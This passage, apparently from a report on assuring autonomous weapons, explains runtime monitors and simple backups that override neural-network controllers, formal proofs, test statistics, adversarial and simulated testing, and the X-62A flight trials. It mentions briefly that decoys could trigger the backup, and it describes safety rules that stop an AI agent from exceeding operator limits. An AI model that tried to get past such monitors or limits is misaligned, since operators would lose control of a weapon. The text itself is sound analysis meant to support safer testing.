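1. The complex controller, perhaps a neural network, steers the boat in normal operation.
2. A monitor repeatedly measures the distance to the crewed vessel.
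3. A switching rule compares that distance with a threshold.
4. If the boat is too close, a simple backup takes control and stops it.

Some fighter aircraft have a system of this kind to keep them from hitting the ground. Haugh and colleagues quote a Pentagon roadmap that favours the approach for the most complex uncrewed systems, because it shifts the burden of analysis and testing to a simpler mechanism.

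Suppose the boat must stay at least 50 metres from the anchored crewed vessel. The boat's top speed is 10 metres per second, about 19 knots, and its backup can slow it by 1 metre per second every second. The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 10² ÷ (2 × 1) = 50 metres. The monitor checks the distance every half second and the engines take another second to respond, so the boat could travel 1.5 × 10 = 15 metres before it starts to slow. The distance sensor may also be wrong by up to 5 metres. The backup must therefore take over at a measured distance of 50 + 50 + 15 + 5 = 120 metres.

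| Top speed (m/s) | Distance covered before braking (m) | Braking distance (m) | Measured distance at which the backup takes over (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 75 |
| 10 | 15 | 50 | 120 |
| 15 | 22.5 | 112.5 | 190 |

The backup would stop the boat in time whatever the neural network did, even if it drove the boat straight at the vessel at full speed. But this calculation assumes that the vessel stays still. If the vessel approaches at 5 metres per second, it covers 57.5 metres in the 11.5 seconds that the boat needs to react and stop, so the threshold rises from 120 to 177.5 metres. If the vessel keeps coming, stopping is not enough. The backup then has to steer the boat away, which makes the backup more complex and means it needs more verification.

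A wide threshold also makes the boat less useful, since it might barely be able to move in a crowded harbour. An enemy could exploit this by using decoys to make it stop. Haugh and colleagues write that research is needed on attacks designed to set off the backup, and point out that the safety mechanism itself needs verification.

Engineers have done part of that work for an underwater maintenance vehicle with a safety monitor called the Last Response Engine. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) reports a proof that the model of this monitor cannot deadlock, meaning it never reaches a state with no next step. The proof rules out one way for the monitor to fail, but it does not show that the monitor's limits are right.

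Designers also have to decide whether people can overrule the backup. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a robot that inspects a nuclear store. It slows down when radiation passes one threshold, and above a higher one it halts and waits for someone to retrieve it. In both cases it ignores its operator's commands, to prevent unsafe overrides. In a weapon, it would make sense to block commands to continue but always accept a command to stop.

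### The DARPA underwater vehicle

Researchers have tried several of these methods together on a small underwater vehicle, in the Assured Autonomy programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The vehicle follows a pipe or cable while avoiding obstacles. It has no GPS and relies on sonar, and currents push it in ways its designers can only partly predict.

The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes how researchers verified the neural networks that label the parts of a sonar image and some aspects of the closed loop. They also used simulation to validate their models, and ran reachability analysis during operation to allow for uncertainty about the surroundings. The proofs covered only parts of the vehicle, so they did not show that the whole vehicle was safe.

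*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) describes a proof based on the same programme's challenge problem. The vehicle counts as safe if it will stay between 10 and 50 metres from the pipe, within range of its sonar, for the next 30 seconds. It is controlled by a neural network that learned by trial and error and issues one command every two seconds. In the scenario, the vehicle is heading towards the pipe and must turn sharply before it comes within 10 metres.

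The researchers used a simplified model of the vehicle's motion, and verification succeeded only for certain combinations of distance and heading, leaving no guarantee for the rest. The paper therefore focuses on monitors, which estimate during operation whether the assumptions behind a proof still hold. The "real" vehicle in this study was also a detailed simulator, so the results do not show how well the guarantee would hold with real currents and sonar. Thirty seconds is also short, though it might be long enough for a backup to stop the vehicle safely.

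### Where the guarantee ends

A proof applies to a model of the system, and that model may be wrong. If a strong current reduced the uncrewed boat's deceleration from 1 to 0.8 metres per second squared, its braking distance would grow from 50 to 62.5 metres. It could then end up only 37.5 metres from the anchored vessel, even though every step of the original calculation was correct. The workshop report describes a similar problem with a robot arm for catching space debris. Some requirements seemed satisfied in simulation, but tests on a physical arm revealed gaps.

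The sensors may be wrong too. The boat's calculation allows for an error of 5 metres, but not for a radar that misses a wooden dinghy altogether. The monitor would then have no distance to compare with the threshold, and the backup would never take over. Similarly, a rule against firing at friendly aircraft could not have prevented the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, because the system misclassified the aircraft as missiles. A second, independent sensor would reduce the risk, provided the same fog or jamming did not make both fail.

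Software updates are another difficulty because any change to a system can invalidate the proofs about it. This was a bigger obstacle when a single proof could take 50 hours. Engineers can now quickly recheck a network the size of ACAS Xu's after each retraining. They can also recheck a large image network, but those checks still cover only small changes to particular photographs.

The hardest question to formalise is whether something is a lawful target. Engineers would have to specify mathematically which sensor readings come from lawful targets. If they could do that, they would not need to train a network to recognise targets. Lawfulness also depends on facts that the sensors may not capture. A tank whose crew is trying to surrender can look like any other tank, and an attack on a tank in active use may still be unlawful because of the harm to nearby civilians. Engineers might prove that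 small changes to an image would not change the network's label from "tractor" to "tank", which would defeat some attempts to fool the drone, but they could not prove that the drone attacks only lawful targets.

### Why narrow properties are still worth proving

Proof is useful even though it cannot settle which targets are lawful. Some failures, such as a weapon killing its own crew, involve no legal dispute, and engineers can express many of the safeguards against them as positions, times and switches. They could try to prove that a drone never arms its warhead within 500 metres of its launch point, or that it always breaks off after receiving a recall order. The US directive's rule for attacks that overrun their intended time or area is also precise enough for engineers to prove that a drone's software follows it, once a commander has entered the limits.

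Such a keep-out zone would protect the launch crew even if the recognition network misclassified their truck as a tank, as long as the drone's estimate of its own position was accurate. Civilian engineers already use similar limits. In a simulated warehouse for a robotics competition, researchers monitored the distance between a moving robot and a human worker, and based the limits on standards for robots that work alongside people.

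Keep-out zones work best for people whose location is known. A launch crew can stay where it is, but a patrol may have moved since it last reported its position. A zone can also endanger the crew it is meant to protect, because the drone could not defend them against an enemy vehicle that got within 500 metres. A proof that a weapon never fires at the wrong moment does not show that it will fire when people depend on it, as the soldiers at Dhahran did.

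Even so, a narrow proof can greatly reduce the remaining testing. Testers can decide whether to trust the boat's 50-metre limit without predicting everything its neural network might do. They need to measure how quickly the boat stops in different seas, how long the backup takes to respond, how accurate the distance sensor is and how often it misses a vessel.

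## Tests of the AI model and tests in simulation

A proof can show that a drone stays out of a keep-out zone, but testers have to measure how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank. They can start before the drone flies, by giving its recognition model thousands of labelled images and counting the errors. The model has two jobs, which *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of recognition in radar images, calls detection and classification. Detection finds the places in an image that may contain a target, and classification names the object at each place. A model can therefore miss a tank, or find it and misidentify it.

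### Four sets of images

Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), developers and testers divide their data into four sets:

- Developers fit the model to the training set. Nobody may use these images to judge how the weapon performs.
- Developers use the validation set to compare versions of the model and adjust its settings. (This is a different use of the word from validation as a check that a system suits its task.)
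- Developers and testers share the test set, which they use to measure the finished model.
- Testers keep the independent test set to themselves. It has no image in common with the other three sets.

According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), developers typically hold back 10 to 30% of their data for testing.

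Developers who can see a test set tend to tune the model to it, even without meaning to. Suppose they train 20 versions, each of which would name 90% of vehicles correctly in the long run, and test them all on the same 100 images. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score about 95% on average, purely by luck, and the developers would choose that version and report that score. On images they had never used, that version would score about 90%. A larger test set reduces this effect, and keeping the test set secret removes it.

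Training and test sets can share no images and still be poorly separated. A model that has memorised one picture of a tank will probably recognise another picture of the same tank from almost the same angle. For this reason, Shaya (2026) avoided making a new random split of the radar images in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* It would be safer for testers to keep all the images of a given vehicle, place or day in one set.

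### Why most alarms can be false

Recall is the share of real targets that the model flags. The false alarm rate is the share of non-targets that it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

Suppose a drone examines 10,000 objects, of which 10 are valid targets. Its model flags 95% of the targets and 1% of everything else. On average, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
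|---|---|---|---|
| Valid targets | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Everything else | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |
| All objects | 109.4 | 9,890.6 | 10,000 |

Precision is 9.5 ÷ 109.4, or 8.7%, so fewer than one flag in ten is correct. Yet the model labels 99% of the objects correctly, and a model that never flagged anything would label 99.9% correctly. As the Department of Defense warns, overall accuracy is a poor guide when targets are rare.

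A laboratory test could easily hide the problem. If the test set held 5,000 targets and 5,000 other objects, the same model would flag 4,750 targets and 50 other objects, and its precision would be 99%. Only the mix of objects has changed, which researchers call a label shift, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains. Testers therefore can't estimate precision on a real mission without estimating how common targets will be. In the earlier 10,000-object example, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1% for half the flags to be correct.

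The false alarms matter to the drone's own side because some of the other objects are friendly vehicles. If there were 40 of them, a model that flagged 1% would flag two friendly vehicles every five missions. But a friendly tank looks more like an enemy tank than a tractor does. If the model flagged 10% of friendly vehicles, it would flag four per mission, and its overall false alarm rate could still be 1%, because friendly vehicles are a small part of the total. Testers need a separate false alarm rate for friendly vehicles, measured on the types that will actually be nearby.

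Developers can reduce false alarms by requiring a stronger match before the model flags an object, but the model then misses more targets. Some developers combine precision and recall into one figure, the F1 score, which the Department of Defense criticises for treating the two as equally important. A model with 90% precision and 60% recall has an F1 score of 72%, and so does a model with 60% precision and 90% recall. Soldiers advancing near a tank-hunting drone would be safer with the first model. Soldiers in barracks behind a missile-defence battery might prefer the second, since a missed missile could kill them.

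### New scenes, camouflage and bad conditions

How well a model performs in unfamiliar conditions depends partly on which image features it has learned to use. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduces a larger replacement for the 1990s dataset MSTAR, reports that more than half of studies on recognising targets in radar images still use MSTAR. The dataset shows ten military vehicles on grass, and modern networks identify the vehicle correctly in about 99% of images. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained a network on the remaining strip of ground. The network still identified the correct vehicle 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A network can therefore score well on MSTAR by learning which ground appears with which vehicle.

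The newer dataset has 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. Shaya trained networks on two plain scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested them on a factory area, a town and woodland. Random guessing would identify the correct type 2.5% of the time.

| Part of the image used | Correct in the training scenes | Correct in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
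| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

Removing the background improved the result in the new scenes, so the background had been misleading the network. This was a severe test, because telling 40 types of vehicle apart is harder than telling tanks from everything else, and a military developer would train on more than two scenes. The 96.8% may also be too high, if the images held back from the training scenes included near-copies of the training images. Even so, a test team that checked only familiar scenes would not have seen the drop. Shaya's method of checking the background's effect needs only two extra training runs.

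Accuracy also depended on viewing angle. It averaged 57% when the nearest training images were 15 degrees steeper or shallower than the test images, and 26% when the gap was 45 degrees.

Another of Shaya's experiments is relevant to friendly fire. The network's training images showed 30 vehicle types at the test angle and the other 10 only at an angle 45 degrees away. It identified 9% of the test images of those 10 types correctly and mislabeled 90% as one of the other 30. If a weapon's image library lacked an ally's vehicle at the relevant angle, the weapon might identify it as an enemy model. Shaya's network had to choose one of the 40 types, but a weapon's designers could add an "unknown" option. Shaya suggests a simpler safeguard, which is possible because the viewing angle is known: the system can refer an image to an analyst when the closest library image is from too different an angle.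 An autonomous drone has no analyst, but it could hold its fire instead.

Camouflage causes similar trouble. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) at the Dutch research organisation TNO trained a detector on 360 pictures of uncamouflaged military vehicles of 15 types. They measured how accurately it identified and located vehicles using mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. The detector scored 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on vehicles under real foliage, netting or special camouflage covers. Most of the camouflaged vehicles were close to the camera and easy to see, so the detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart. At longer range, it might also have failed to find them.

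A detector that misses drones endangers the people who rely on it. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026) tested detectors that look for drones in thermal images, as a weapon guarding a base might. The best one missed more than 40% of the drones. It did worse when a drone was tiny in the image, in front of a cluttered city background or at nearly the same temperature as its surroundings. Training data affected the results more than the detector's version or size did. These results are for single frames, and a real system would have many frames to find the same drone in. But later frames may be no easier if the drone stays tiny or blends into the background.

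It would be useful to detect from a weapon's own outputs when it is making more mistakes. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) finds that a common family of methods for doing this tends to overestimate a detector's performance when conditions change. A crew that relied on such an estimate could trust the weapon too much as it became less reliable.

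### Attempts to fool the model

In adversarial testing, a team plays the enemy and tries to make the system fail. The Department of Defense recommends repeating these tests with varied methods as testers learn more about the system, and checking that each layer of defence works.

*When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) describes tests of this kind on disguised drone boats. Patterns designed to fool camera detectors hid some of the boats but never made a detector label one as a harmless vessel. Glare and spray increased the share of missed boats by up to 22 percentage points, while rough seas made little difference. A boat hidden from the camera would still appear on radar, and the mismatch could raise an alarm. Without the patterns, the detectors could find only 33 to 37 of the boats, so the percentages are rough.

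These tests measured whether an attacker could hide a hostile boat. To protect friendly forces, testers also need to know whether an enemy could make a friendly vehicle look hostile, which was one of Senator Gallego's concerns. A weapon that passes either kind of test has resisted only the tricks that the testers tried, and an enemy who captures the weapon can look for other tricks that work.

### Simulated missions

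A drone whose model identifies every vehicle correctly may still turn too late or attack from the wrong direction. Simulation lets testers study the whole mission. They can run the drone's actual software on a computer that supplies artificial sensor data, receives the software's commands and calculates where the drone would go.

In automatic domain randomization, testers set a range for each condition and an algorithm picks values within those ranges, so testers do not have to write every scenario by hand. The algorithm can vary the surroundings, such as light, weather and terrain, and also the drone itself, for example by adding noise to its camera or weakening its controls. Experts still have to choose the ranges, and the simulation will not test the drone in snow unless someone includes it.

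Researchers can also use simulation to isolate what causes a detector's performance to change. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) recommends synthetic images as a "probe" because researchers can control what changes between one image and the next. In *Multiple Distribution Shift* (2025), Ngu, Taparia and colleagues made simulated aerial datasets for six weather conditions, with a baseline detector for each, and test sets with mixed weather. Other researchers can use these to measure how a detector trained on one kind of weather performs in another.

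Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical. Ten conditions with five settings each give about 9.8 million combinations. At one second per run, a single computer would need 113 days to test them all. Some drone software runs only in real time, and if each mission lasted ten minutes, the same computer would need about 186 years.

### Searching for the edge of safe behaviour

Testers can avoid most of those runs by looking for the boundary between success and failure. Suppose a friendly vehicle drives up to the target after the drone has begun its attack. In simulation, the drone breaks off in time if it is still 1,000 metres away when the vehicle arrives, but not if it is 200 metres away. The search program tries the midpoint, 600 metres, and the drone succeeds, so the boundary lies between 200 and 600. At 400 metres it fails, so the boundary lies between 400 and 600.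 After five steps, the program has narrowed the boundary to a 25-metre band in a total of seven runs, compared with the 33 needed to check every 25 metres.

This method works only if there is one boundary and each run has a predictable outcome. If wind or sensor noise is random, the program has to repeat runs and estimate how often the drone succeeds. If there are many conditions, it can build a statistical approximation of the simulator that is faster to run, and use it to choose new runs where the result seems to change fastest. The Department of Defense recommends using such searches to decide where to test the real system. Testers would learn more from live flights at about 500 metres than from flights at 1,000, where the drone should succeed easily. But a search can still miss a small range of conditions in which the drone fails, inside a region that looks safe.

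### Mixing real and simulated elements

Testers can also combine simulation with real equipment, which the military calls live, virtual and constructive testing. Live elements are real people using real equipment. In virtual elements, real people operate simulated equipment, such as a tank simulator. In constructive elements, a computer simulates both the people and the equipment. The Department of Defense advises starting with mostly constructive tests and adding virtual and live elements as the system matures.

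For example, the real drone could fly over an empty range while a computer inserts enemy tanks into its video feed and a soldier in a simulator drives a friendly vehicle among them. Nobody is hurt if the drone targets the friendly vehicle, and the testers learn how the drone behaves in real wind. However, the inserted vehicles never pass through the camera's lens, so the flight does not test whether the camera could pick out a real one. The timing also has to be right. If the video lags by half a second and the drone flies at 40 metres per second, each vehicle appears in the video where it should have appeared when the drone was 20 metres further back.

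### Checking the simulator itself

Engineers call the difference between simulated and real conditions the reality gap. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues measured one form of it in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026). They trained vehicle detectors on infrared images from three drone datasets and tested them on real infrared images from two others, where the detectors scored 50.8 and 25.6 for mean average precision. The researchers then used generative AI to turn colour photographs from the two new datasets into artificial infrared images, and added these to the training data. The scores rose to 60.1 and 38.4 but remained below those of detectors trained on real infrared images from the same datasets. Colour photographs do not record which engines have been running, so the AI had to guess some of the heat patterns.

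Stein and colleagues had similar results with artificial camouflage. Adding it to the training pictures raised the score on real camouflaged vehicles from 56.8 to 69.9. For multi-spectral camouflage, a specialised military covering that the image generator reproduced poorly, the average score fell from 75.4 to 70.9, though scores varied between training runs. The score reached 79.8 after the researchers adjusted the generator using 14 pairs of images and put more of its pictures into the training data. Artificial images can therefore help or harm, depending on how well they match real ones.

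Both studies concern training images. Testers must separately run each weapon through the same missions in a simulator and in the field to check whether the simulated results predict the real ones. The Department of Defense tells them to compare the spread of the results as well as the average. Suppose the drone first recognises a friendly vehicle at an average of 900 metres both in the simulator and on the range, and needs at least 600 metres to break off safely. The standard deviation is 50 metres in the simulator and 200 metres on the range. If the distances follow a bell curve, the real drone recognises the vehicle too late about 7% of the time, and the simulated drone about once in a billion runs.

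The Department of Defense requires officials to accredit a simulator for a stated purpose. One that predicts a drone's flight path well may still be unfit for testing its camera. The department also wants testers to check that the simulator has realistic sensor inputs, accurate timing and enough of the real world's randomness. Testers can check these things only where they have real data, but they use simulation partly because some conditions are too dangerous, rare or expensive to test live. In those conditions, they have to assume that the simulator is still accurate.

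For this reason, failures in simulation are often more useful than successes. If the simulated drone attacks a friendly vehicle, engineers can look for the cause and testers can try to reproduce the mistake safely on a range. A million successful runs support trust only in the conditions that the simulator represents well. The Patriot's simulated tests before 2003 did not represent real conditions well enough.

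More computing power does not remove this limit. Sifakis writes in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) that safety-critical systems need failure rates of around one per 100 million hours, which AI components alone cannot currently guarantee. Ten thousand simulated drones running in real time would accumulate 100 million hours in about 14 months. But if the simulator made fog too easy to see through, every foggy hour in that total would have the same error.

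## Live trials and how many are needed

In a live trial, testers put the real weapon in real wind, dust and radio noise, so they don't depend on a simulator to model those conditions correctly. But each run costs money, takes up range time and may put people at risk. A team that can simulate a million missions may be able to fly only a few hundred. It has to choose those runs carefully and know how much it can conclude from a few hundred good results.

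### Designing a trial

Testers first list the factors that might change how the weapon behaves. For autonomous systems, the Department of Defense suggests weather and light, terrain, clutter such as wildlife and bystanders, enemy actions, and the number and roles of friendly forces nearby. These could easily combine in billions or trillions of ways, so testers use design of experiments, a branch of statistics for getting the most information from a small number of runs.

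For the tank-hunting drone, the team might pick four factors with two settings each, which gives 16 combinations. It could fly these eight:

| Run | Light | Terrain | Jamming | Friendly vehicle near target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Open | Off | No |
| 2 | Night | Open | Off | Yes |
| 3 | Day | Woodland | Off | Yes |
| 4 | Night | Woodland | Off | No |
| 5 | Day | Open | On | Yes |
| 6 | Night | Open | On | No |
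| 7 | Day | Woodland | On | No |
| 8 | Night | Woodland | On | Yes |

The team measures the effect of jamming by comparing the four runs that had it with the four that did not. Each group has two night runs, two woodland runs and two runs with a friendly vehicle, so those factors balance out. The team can use the same eight runs to measure the effects of light, terrain and friendly vehicles. But eight runs cannot separate some combined effects. If darkness and woodland together cause extra trouble, the results look the same as if jamming and a friendly vehicle together had caused it. A team that suspected either effect would have to fly the other eight combinations to tell them apart.

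The order of the runs should be random. If the team flew all the runs without jamming in the morning and all the runs with jamming in the afternoon, a rising wind could look like an effect of jamming. Full randomness is often impractical, since testers can't switch between day and night after each run.

Before the first flight, the team also has to define failure. The Department of Defense suggests tracking major failures, minor failures, loss of control and incorrect decisions. A drone that destroys the right tank after flying through a forbidden zone has both succeeded and failed, which a single score would not show. The team also needs to decide in advance when to discard a run, for instance if the range's own jammer breaks down, because people who decide after seeing the result may be tempted to discard the failures. Where possible, the team should record distances and times as well as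 passes and fails. Otherwise, a drone that breaks off 10 metres from a friendly vehicle gets the same pass as one that breaks off at 400 metres, even though it came much closer to failing.

Live developmental tests take place on a closed range, where the team controls what the weapon encounters. A drone being tested might carry an inert warhead, and empty trucks could stand in for friendly vehicles. A separate device can shut the drone down if it crosses the range boundary. A test aircraft with a cockpit can carry a safety pilot, who takes over if the AI does something dangerous.

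These precautions also affect the results, because once a safety pilot takes over, nobody can find out whether the AI would have recovered. Leaving that run out of the count probably removes one of the most dangerous runs. It would be better to report every takeover and how the team scored it.

CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends broadening the Pentagon's test safety policies to account for uncrewed systems, which pose different risks to human life than crewed ones do. This could make testing more efficient, although people on the ground and in other aircraft would still need protection.

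### What a run of successes proves

Suppose the drone attacks a friendly vehicle in a fraction p of its missions. The chance that it doesn't do so is 1 − p in one trial and (1 − p)ⁿ across n independent trials. If p were 10%, the drone would have a 12% chance of completing 20 trials without a failure, so 20 successes are weak evidence that p is below 10%.

The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

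(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the limit is close to 3/n.

| Trials, all without failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

In the last row, the team needs 29,956 clean trials to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000. At ten trials a day, that would take more than eight years. If one failure occurs, the team has to add the probability of exactly one failure to the left side of the equation, and the number of trials rises to about 47,400. With two failures, it rises to about 63,000.

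A rate of 1 in 10,000 is not especially strict for a weapon that an army uses often. Over 100,000 missions, it would mean ten attacks on friendly vehicles on average.

After 100 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could be 3% or zero, so the upper limit is not an estimate of that rate. A good weapon can also fail the test by bad luck. A drone with a true rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, would have a 26% chance of at least one failure in 29,956 trials. If the team instead planned about 47,400 trials and allowed one failure, the same drone would pass 92% of the time. The team has to choose its plan in advance, because extending the trial whenever a failure occurs raises the chance of accepting a bad weapon above 5%.

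All these numbers hold only if the trials are independent, the weapon does not change, and the test conditions represent those in service.

Runs are not independent when they share the same circumstances. Suppose the team flies 300 clean runs in ten batches of 30, each batch on one afternoon, at one site, against one arrangement of vehicles. In the extreme case where every run in a batch must turn out the same way, the team has ten independent results, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 26% instead of 1%. In real trials, the limit usually falls between those figures.

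Whenever engineers fix a fault, they change the weapon, so strictly speaking the count of trials starts again at zero. But a programme that never updates its software during testing leaves known faults in place.

Unrepresentative test conditions can be the most serious problem. If the drone always failed in falling snow, and snow fell during 2% of missions, its failure rate would be at least 2%, and thousands of successful trials in dry weather would not reveal it. *Operational Testing of Systems with Autonomy* (Wojton, Porter and colleagues, 2019) compares testing machines with how we judge people. We expect an 18-year-old to be able to walk on sand, snow and asphalt because people have a general method of walking, but testers need evidence before assuming that a machine has one.

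### Failure rates too low to measure

Aviation engineers faced a more extreme form of this problem before weapons testers did. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours on average before it fails, so testers with one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years, and a single failure would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

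Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then examined two possible shortcuts. One is to fix each fault as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls and extend the curve. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. But if that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

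The other shortcut is redundancy. Three teams write separate versions of the program, and the versions vote on each output. If each version fails once in a million executions, runs once a second and fails independently of the others, the chance that two fail together during an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without independence, it could be as high as about 1%. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson gave a million inputs to 27 versions of one program. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Designers of a weapon could run into the same problem if they trained two recognition networks on the same pictures and used them to check each other.

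Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how confident an observer should be in a system that has run for some time without failing. They derived that, for an observer who starts with no information, the chance of the system surviving another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 and a 10% chance of another 9,000. The observer would have to see a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of a billion more.

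Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Any of the fixes could also have introduced a new fault, which most of the reliability models did not account for.

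How much of this applies to weapons is debatable. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because armed forces accept some risk from complex technology in return for protection against the enemy. Nobody needs to show that a tank-hunting drone fails only once in a billion missions. But even much lower requirements are hard to test, since showing a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 trials.

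There is no single failure rate below which testing stops working. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that other authors had attributed such a threshold to them. The failure rate that testers can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and the money available. By 2011 faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but Littlewood and Strigini thought this shifted the doubt to the test set-up and to the software that checks whether each answer is right.

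### Ways to manage with fewer trials

**Earlier evidence.** A Bayesian analysis assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, based on what testers already know, and updates those probabilities after every trial. To show that a drone's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, a team with no earlier evidence needs 2,995 clean trials. Suppose the team has already run 20,000 clean missions in simulation and judges ten of them to be worth one live trial. The simulations then count as 2,000 live trials, and the team needs to fly only 995 more.

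The saving comes entirely from the exchange rate of ten to one. If the simulator is poorer than the team thinks and the right rate is 100 to one, the same evidence supports a limit of only about 1 in 400. Littlewood and Strigini give a more extreme example. After only 1,000 hours of testing, an observer can conclude that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure only if they essentially believed that before testing began. Littlewood and Strigini are also cautious about relying on a developer's record. If a development method has worked ten times out of ten, an observer who began with no information should give it an 11 in 12 chance of working next time. That calculation assumes the new product resembles the old ones, and they know of no convincing way to measure similarity for software.

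**Stopping early.** In a sequential test, the team examines the results after every run and stops as soon as they are clear enough. Say it wants to tell a good drone, which fails 1% of the time, from a bad one, which fails 5% of the time, with about a 5% risk of error either way. It keeps a running ratio that shows how much better the results fit the good drone than the bad one:

1. The ratio starts at 1.
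2. Each success multiplies it by 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.04.
3. Each failure divides it by 5.
4. The team accepts the drone when the ratio reaches 19 and rejects it when the ratio falls to 1/19.

A drone that never fails passes after 72 runs, and one that fails once at the start can pass after 112. A drone that fails its first two runs is rejected. A test of fixed length with the same error rates would take 181 runs. The team must set its stopping rule beforehand, and it still needs independent trials in representative conditions. The method helps much less with rare failures. To distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in 10,000 with the same risk of error, the team would need about 32,700 trials without a failure before it could accept the drone.

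The Department of Defense recommends Bayesian statistics and sequential testing for autonomous systems, though it uses "sequential testing" more broadly to mean that each round of tests should build on the last.

Testing dangerous situations on purpose can reduce the number of trials the most. The drone can attack a friendly vehicle only if one is within reach. If that is true in 2% of missions, 1,000 randomly chosen trials would include only about 20 in which the drone could make this mistake. The team could instead put a friendly vehicle near the target in every trial. To keep the overall rate below 1 in 10,000 missions, it has to show that the drone attacks the vehicle in less than 0.5% of these encounters, because 2% of 0.5% is 0.01%. That takes 598 trials without a failure, compared with 29,956 if the trials are chosen at random.

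This is a real gain, but it depends on the 2% being right. In a crowded battle where friendly vehicles were within reach in 20% of missions, the same 598 trials would support a limit of only 1 in 1,000. The trials also have to cover the vehicles, distances and angles that will occur in service. If the team tests only the worst encounters, the results will show where the drone fails but not how often it will fail in service.

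After a software change, engineers can repeat earlier tests, called regression tests, to check that what used to work still does. Littlewood and Strigini describe small changes to a trusted design as a normal source of confidence in engineering, though usually a weaker one for software. The argument assumes that engineers know what the change can affect. If they replace the drone's radio software and have kept it separate from the targeting software, most of the old targeting evidence may still apply. But retraining the recognition network can alter any of its weights, so it may leave no part of the network unchanged.

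For a retrained network, the team could replay sensor recordings from earlier flights through the old and new versions and look for decisions that differ. If the versions disagreed on 12 recordings out of 10,000, those 12 would be good candidates for new live trials. But the recordings show only what happened under the old version. If the new version would have turned left where the old one turned right, no recording shows what its camera would have seen next.

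### What real programmes have published

The best-known trials of AI in combat aircraft use the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that the AI flies with safety pilots aboard. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, rode in the X-62A in May 2024 while the AI pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour. The flight showed that Kendall was willing to trust the aircraft, but statistically, a single success rules out only failure rates above 95%.

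A more informative series of flights followed in April 2026. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the AI completed 27 intercepts in eight flights against a T-38, a crewed training jet. An infrared sensor on the X-62A tracked the T-38 and passed the data to the AI, which steered the X-62A into position. Earlier tests had relied more on simulated target information, so these flights addressed part of the gap between simulation and reality. The Air Force announced the results on 4 August (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*).

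Ryan does not give the number of attempts, the definition of a completed intercept or the number of times a pilot took over. The upper limit on the AI's failure rate depends on these details. If the AI made 27 independent attempts and all succeeded, the limit is 10.5%. If it made 30 and failed three times, the limit is about 24%. If the intercepts within each flight were so alike that only the eight flights count as independent, even a perfect record gives a limit of 31%. None of these figures applies to choosing a target, because the testers supplied the aircraft for the AI to intercept.

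A second X-62A programme in the same month tested safety rules meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by operators. Bennet (2026), in *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test*, reports that the aircraft carried a third-party AI agent and that engineers finished the ground tests for both programmes within three months. Bennet does not report how often the agent tried to exceed a limit or how often the rules stopped it, the two figures that would matter for operators' safety.

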